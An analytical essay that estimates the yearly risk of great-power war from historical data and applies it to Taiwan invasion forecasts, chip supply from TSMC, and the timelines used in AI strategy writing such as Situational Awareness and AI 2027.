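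According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted an average of two systemic wars (wars that engulf the whole system of major states) per century over the past five centuries, or about a 2 percent chance a year. The psychologist Steven Pinker counted all wars between great powers. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he calculated that at the 1495 to 1945 rate, the chance of only one such war in 65 years was one in a thousand. If the wars were independent, this implies about one every seven years, or a 13 percent chance a year.

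*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a list of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and calls the deadliest quarter "large". *On (the Likelihood of) War* (Coulson, 2022) uses a different catalogue and concludes that large-scale war could break out more often than once in ninety years.

| What counts | Period | Average frequency | Chance per year | Chance in six years |
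|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large war between any states | 1823–1939 | One per 6.2 years | 16% | 65% |
| Large war between any states | 1940–2003 | One per 12.8 years | 8% | 39% |
| Any war between great powers | 1495–1945 | One per 7 years | 13% | 57% |
| Systemic war | Past five centuries | Two per century | 2% | 11% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War | 1823–2003 | One per 161 years | 0.6% | 4% |

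Even the list of wars is open to dispute. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter 2020) describes a newer dataset that includes conflicts with 500 battle deaths and adds Soviet participation in Korea and Chinese participation in Vietnam. On that list, American and Chinese forces were on opposite sides in two wars after 1945, so it seems less clear that great-power war ended with the Second World War.

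### Has war declined?

Pinker argues that war has declined, while Braumoeller and Clauset think the evidence is too weak to say so. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Pinker mainly uses deaths relative to population. National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike* gives his figures as 60 deaths per 100,000 people in the first half of the twentieth century and 0.3 more recently. Braumoeller objects that the world's population has grown enormously, so the rate can fall even if wars do not get smaller. Clauset adds that dividing by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent.

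However, a government's risk of getting into a war matters more for a dated forecast than a person's risk of dying in one. Clauset accepts in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that the risk of dying has fallen, and says this does not contradict his finding that wars keep starting at a stable rate.

To test for a change, Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed and each war's size was drawn at random from the real ones. In 62 percent of them, at least one period was as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. He estimated that the post-1945 pattern would have to last about another century before it was clearly more than luck. In his data, the exception was the period from 1914 to 1939, which had 10 of the 19 large wars before 1940. The other 9 occurred in the preceding 91 years, a rate of about one per decade, which is close to the rate after 1940.

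Clauset's test is better evidence that the world as a whole has not become peaceful than it is of how great powers behave. Most of his 95 wars were between smaller states, so they could easily hide a fall in wars between nuclear powers. Other researchers do find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) puts the most likely break in battle deaths at 1950, but also lists 1939 and 1965 as likely candidates, so the timing is very uncertain.

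Pinker's result of one in a thousand is compatible with Braumoeller's. If the yearly chance of systemic war is 2 percent, the chance of avoiding one for seventy years is 24 percent, which is unremarkable. If the yearly chance of a war between great powers is 13 percent, the chance of avoiding one for that long is less than one in ten thousand. The peace since 1945 is therefore strong evidence that ordinary great-power wars have become rarer than in earlier centuries, but weak evidence that world wars have. Nuclear weapons are a plausible reason for the decline in ordinary great-power wars, but they would also make any war that did start much worse.

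Short periods of calm are poor evidence either way. Reiter noted in July 2020 that, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states, its longest such peace since before Napoleon. Russia invaded Ukraine nineteen months later.

### Converting a yearly hazard

If the yearly hazard is h, the chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − h. The chance of getting through n years is that number multiplied by itself n times, so:

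chance of war within n years = 1 − (1 − h)^n

If the chance of war is 3 percent a year, the chance of six peaceful years is 0.97^6, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of war. Over 25 years the chance of war is 53 percent. By the same formula, a 10 percent chance of war within four years is equivalent to about 2.6 percent a year.

In a poll reported in Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026), 46 percent of Americans and 40 percent of Germans thought a world war likely within five years. At Braumoeller's rate of 2 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 10 percent. The poll figures are shares of people, not probabilities, but anyone who calls such a war likely is estimating a chance far above the historical rate and needs specific evidence to justify it.

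The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the hazard is constant. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts involving the same two states follow a power law. Taken literally, the risk falls as peace lasts, so that after twenty years of peace it is about half what it was after ten. The same pattern could arise if some pairs of states were more prone to conflict than others. Either way, the world average is a poor guide to the risk for one pair. A 2 percent chance of systemic war somewhere also covers every possible set of opponents, so the share for a war over Taiwan must be smaller unless there is particular reason to fear that one.

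### What the expired dates say about the hazard

Several people gave dates for a war over Taiwan that have now passed. Their forecasts all covered parts of the same five years, 2021 to 2025, and the same two rivals, so a single war would have made several of the forecasters look right. Because the failures are not independent, their number doesn't show that the danger was tiny.

If the annual risk of war was 3 percent, there was an 86 percent chance of five years without war. If it was 1 percent, the chance was 95 percent. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 2021 should have raised the probability of the lower one to only about 53 percent by the end of 2025. Ten more officials whose forecast dates passed in the same period would not change that figure, because they would not add any years of peace.

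By the usual statistical standard, an annual risk of war can be ruled out if the observed peace would have had less than a 5 percent chance at that level of risk. Ruling out a 3 percent risk takes 99 years without a great-power war, and there have been 81 since 1945. Higher risks can be ruled out sooner. A 13 percent risk could be ruled out after 22 years, and a forecast that war was certain in 2025 was proved wrong after one year.

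## How AI strategy uses war dates, and what the record supports

Anyone planning for advanced AI has to combine an uncertain yearly risk of war with an uncertain date for the technology. Since 2024, several writers on AI strategy have compared the 2027 date for Taiwan with their own dates for AI. They care about Taiwan mainly because its factories make most of the chips that train AI systems, so a war there could slow AI progress everywhere. Some also expect AI progress to make war more likely. American officials had said that Xi ordered his forces to be *ready* by 2027, but only some of these writers used the date in that sense.

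### Who uses 2027, and for what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known comparison of AI and war dates in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He saw an "eerie convergence" between dates for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and "Taiwan invasion timelines (China ready to invade Taiwan by 2027?)". He calls this an invasion timeline, but his parenthetical and the news report he links to both give a readiness date. That makes the coincidence less striking, because 2027 is only the year from which China might be able to attack.

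His argument depends little on the war date. He uses it to suggest that AGI might arrive during a world war, but his main recommendations are to protect AI labs from spies and to build data centres in the United States. Both follow from his view that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He wrote that moving more chip production to the United States "would be nice" but mattered less than having the data centres there. Someone who expected an invasion in 2027 would be unlikely to rank chip production so low, unless he thought it was already too late to build the factories.

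The year in the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, refers to AI progress and has nothing to do with China's army. According to the summary on its website, companies may automate AI research by then. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an AI discussion forum, Chinese leaders in the original scenario contemplate an invasion or blockade only because the United States has more computing power. The essay objects that China might attack for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes AGI seriously, and that AI forecasters rarely allow for this.

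In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also tied conflict to AI progress. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They expect this to involve cyberattacks on data centres, or even strikes on them and their energy supply. The forecast depends on how far a rival has got, not on the year. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want high-end chips made domestically to avoid the risks around Taiwan, a good reason that doesn't depend on a predicted war date.

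Other writers did treat the date for readiness as a date for war. In *One-China*, the chip analyst Hutcheson (2026) wrote that he had predicted the conflict would start in 2027. Citing Xi's deadline for the army to be ready, he expected "a go/no-go decision in 2027 or 2028 at the latest". But a leader whose army is ready can put off the decision for as long as he likes. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) was more careful, judging that China would probably be prepared enough by 2027 to invade as a "war of choice", but that without a specific trigger its leaders would focus in the short term on domestic conditions and preparation.

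Some forum writers moved the date even earlier. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* says the invasion is "currently forecasted to start in 2027". It argues that China might move sooner, because the first forecasts of Russia's attack on Ukraine came only about six months ahead, and models the destruction of Taiwan in March or November 2026. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China brings its plans forward and invades in late 2026. March and November 2026 passed without an invasion, and as of 5 December the late-2026 scenario had less than four weeks left. Both were stories for exploring consequences, so scoring them as forecasts would be unfair, but they started from a date that officials had never given for a war.

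Writers can discuss AI and security without any such date. In a paper on international security, OpenAI says it avoids "predictions about timelines or capability end-states". It instead considers what would happen to nuclear submarines, which take decades to build and replace, if every decade brought a century's worth of advances in military science.

Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts with events up to August 2026 and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. American estimates of Soviet forces had much the same weakness.

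### What the factories in Taiwan supply

Most companies that design advanced chips outsource production, usually to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories put each silicon wafer through hundreds of precise steps, as *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* explains. According to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*, TSMC's factories in Taiwan make nearly all the computing hardware that American AI needs.

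The chips then need to be packaged, which connects them to memory. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that Taiwan does most of this work too, so a chip factory in Arizona reduces dependence on Taiwan much less if its chips still have to cross the Pacific for packaging. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought packaging and specialised memory were the tightest near-term limits on AI chip supply. At the time, AI chips probably took up less than 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced production. He estimated that one very large new factory would cost about $20 billion and that TSMC would need dozens by 2030 to meet demand.

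If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan, existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, but the world would lose growth in computing power. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes that output would otherwise have multiplied by 2.25 each year. At that rate, if nobody else made any chips, the world would have about 44 percent of the computing power it would have had without the war after one year, and about 20 percent after two. The real loss would be smaller, because Intel, TSMC's plant in Arizona and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would still be producing.

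Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The essay also leaves open whether the United States or China would come out ahead, which would depend on whose factories expanded faster. Both countries depend heavily on Taiwan, and Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China during a war.

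Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep its lead in AI, and Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* connects these export controls to the same American reliance on Taiwan. Cutting China off from Taiwanese chips leaves it with less to lose if the factories are destroyed, but letting it buy the chips freely would allow it to catch up in AI. Domino Theory adds that the controls become something to bargain over, since China could use a blockade to demand that Washington relax them.

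A commentator in The Washington Times (2026) argues that control over advanced chip production would give Beijing enormous leverage in the AI race. Beijing probably could not get that control by invading Taiwan. One side or the other would likely destroy the factories, and much of TSMC's advantage is in the knowledge of its engineers, who might not cooperate. China could more plausibly hope to deny the chips to the United States. The arguments for and against export controls don't depend on a war in 2027, only on a real chance of war for as long as the dependence on TSMC lasts.

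### Which would come first

The chance that an invasion comes before some AI milestone can be calculated from a yearly hazard of invasion and a set of probabilities for when the milestone would arrive without a war. In this illustration, the hazard is 3 percent a year from the start of 2027, and the milestone, which could be AI that does most AI research by itself, arrives at the end of 2027, 2029 or 2032.

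| Milestone without a war | Chance of this date | Chance of invasion before it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 30% | 1 − 0.97 = 3.0% | 0.9% |
| End of 2029 | 40% | 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7% | 3.5% |
| End of 2032 | 30% | 1 − 0.97⁶ = 16.7% | 5.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.4% |

The invasion therefore comes first about 9 percent of the time. The latest milestone accounts for more than half of that, because a longer wait leaves more years in which war could start. Someone who moves an AI forecast from 2027 to the 2030s should also assign a higher chance to a war interrupting AI development, even without new evidence about Taiwan.

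Splitting the same 9.4 percent by year of invasion gives 3 points for 2027, 4 for 2028 and 2029 together, and 2.4 for 2030 to 2032, so about two thirds of the risk comes after 2027, the year usually named. The convergence Aschenbrenner described, with an invasion in 2027 and AI arriving at the end of that year, has a 0.9 percent chance.

The result depends heavily on the annual chance of invasion. At 1 percent a year, the invasion comes first about 3 percent of the time, and at 10 percent a year, about 28 percent. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that the betting site Manifold gave a 22 percent chance of invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Those figures imply a chance of about 10 percent a year in 2028 and 2029 if no invasion has happened by then. The essay calls the 22 percent "maybe a bit high", though Manifold's forecasts for Ukraine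 had been too low.

A war would also delay the milestone. If an invasion delayed it by 20 months, a 9.4 percent chance of invasion would push the average arrival date back by about two months. A 15-year delay would push the average back by about 17 months. The average is a poor guide for planning, though, because in nine cases out of ten there would be no delay.

### If AI progress changes the risk of war

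The risk of invasion may rise as the AI milestone gets closer, although the calculation so far assumes it stays constant. Aschenbrenner expects "a limited window" before the leading country gains a permanent lead, which would give its rivals a strong incentive to disable its data centres first. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the side about to come second has a reason to do something dramatic. Lawfare says American officials increasingly describe AI as an arms race that only one country can win, and warns that this view could make Taiwan's factories a target instead of a protection.

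The table shows the effect of letting the hazard change shortly before the milestone. The dates and their probabilities are the same as before.

| Yearly hazard of invasion | Chance that invasion comes first |
|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 9% |
| 10% in the last year before the milestone, otherwise 3% | 16% |
| 10% in the last two years before it, otherwise 3% | 20% |
| 1% in the last year before it, otherwise 3% | 8% |

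A rise in the hazard matters much more than a fall, because 3 percent is already low. But the rise may not take this form. Destroying the factories would stop the United States from getting new chips, but the country would keep the chips it already has. If American companies were only a year from the milestone, they might reach it anyway. To stop them by attacking Taiwan, the Chinese government would have to act several years ahead, when it would be least sure that the danger was real.

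A cyberattack on data centres would be more direct and much less risky than an invasion of Taiwan. Advanced AI could therefore raise the risk of a conflict between the United States and China more than the risk of an invasion. China might also prefer to steal the technology. Aschenbrenner himself thinks theft would be easy, and a state that expects to catch up by theft has less reason to start a war. According to Delaney, the prediction that states would attack depends on three separate claims. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 34 percent.

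The hazard could also rise and fall with events unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan's election in January 2028. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate AI's effect on the hazard. The 10 percent figure in the table shows only how sensitive the answer is.

### Plans that need the date and plans that do not

The uncertainty matters less for some plans than for others.

| Measure | Invasion in 2027 | Invasion after 2030 | No invasion |
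|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing an AI system to finish before a war in 2027 | Useful if it finishes in time | Little use | Less time for safety work, for nothing |
| Buying spare chips in early 2027 | Useful | Mostly outdated | Partly wasted |
| Chip and packaging plants that open in 2030 | Too late | Useful | Useful against other interruptions |
| Protecting AI labs from theft | Useful | Useful | Useful |

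*America's Superintelligence Project* warned that moving supply chains to the United States would take years, "time we may not have". That is possible, but anyone confident that war will come in 2027 would have a reason not to start, since the factories would open too late. The case for building them is strongest if the danger is spread over many years. If the chance of an invasion is 3 percent each year, a plant that opens at the start of 2030 has a 91 percent chance of opening before any invasion.

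Moving production could itself change the hazard. Many people in Taiwan think of the chip industry as a "silicon shield" because an attack would also hurt China and the United States has a reason to help. Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable* describes Washington's wish to stop relying solely on TSMC as a warning sign for Taiwan. If new American plants weakened the shield and raised the yearly hazard from 3 to 4 percent, the chance of an invasion before the milestone would rise from about 9 to 12 percent. The expected loss of chips would still fall if the plants reduced the loss from an invasion by more than about a quarter. But this calculation counts only chips, and the people of Taiwan would bear most of the extra risk.

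*Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal from the *AI 2027* team, doesn't depend on a war date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and keep them in data centres that both sides could inspect. The plan is designed for governments that don't trust each other, and it would be useful whether AGI came in 2028 or 2035, provided the agreement came first. Its weakness is that TSMC is one of the few manufacturers it has to cover, so the two governments would need to cooperate over factories they might fight about. An invasion of Taiwan would probably end the agreement, and a serious crisis could prevent it from being signed.

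### The case for preparing for 2027 anyway

There is still a good argument for finishing some preparations by 2027, because China may be able to attack from about then. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2025), a report to Congress, says that China's constant military activity near the island, together with new landing ships and mobile piers, has improved its ability to blockade or invade "with little advance warning". A Chinese exercise could turn into a blockade within days, so Taiwan may get less than the twelve weeks of public warning that preceded the invasion of Ukraine.

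American forces are also stretched. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another forum essay, points out that the United States has moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf because of the war with Iran. If Beijing thinks this weakness is temporary, it has a reason to act before American weapons stocks recover.

A deadline also prompts people to prepare. Without one, a company will probably put off preparing for the loss of Taiwanese chips, but if it has to be ready by mid-2027, it must find out which parts it lacks. Most of what it could finish by then, such as a tested plan for rationing computing power or a contract with a second supplier, would be just as useful in 2029. General Clark treats 2027 as this kind of deadline for American forces in the Pacific.

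This argument supports cheap measures that a company or government can complete quickly and would not regret. It doesn't show that 2027 is more dangerous than 2028 or 2029, and the American officials who spoke in October 2026 worried more about the later years. Planners would misunderstand the date if they expected war as soon as 2027 began or relaxed once the year ended.

### A closing window on both sides

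The greater danger is that the American and Chinese governments both come to believe that time is running out. If Americans expect to lose Taiwan's chips in 2027, they have a reason to hurry their AI projects. If Beijing sees them hurrying, it may conclude that it will soon be permanently behind and should act first. German generals made a similar argument about Russia in 1914.

Some American officials already talk about AI as a competition with China. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that neither the United States nor China "can take the risk" of the other gaining a decisive advantage, according to Lawfare. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* cites an interview in which Vice President Vance, asked about pausing AI development, worried that China would not pause too. The response argues that AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote partly as a warning about racing, failed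 to make Vance take a pause seriously and may have strengthened the case for going faster.

Correcting the date for Taiwan would remove one bad reason for haste, but it would not end the race, because neither man's argument depends on that date. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win, but he also thinks it may have to stop for about six months at a critical point to make sure its systems are safe. Such a pause could look like giving up the last chance to finish first to someone who believes war is coming in 2027. If the chance of an invasion is 3 percent a year, the extra six months add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance that one comes before the pause is over. Even at 10 percent a year, the pause adds only about 5 points.
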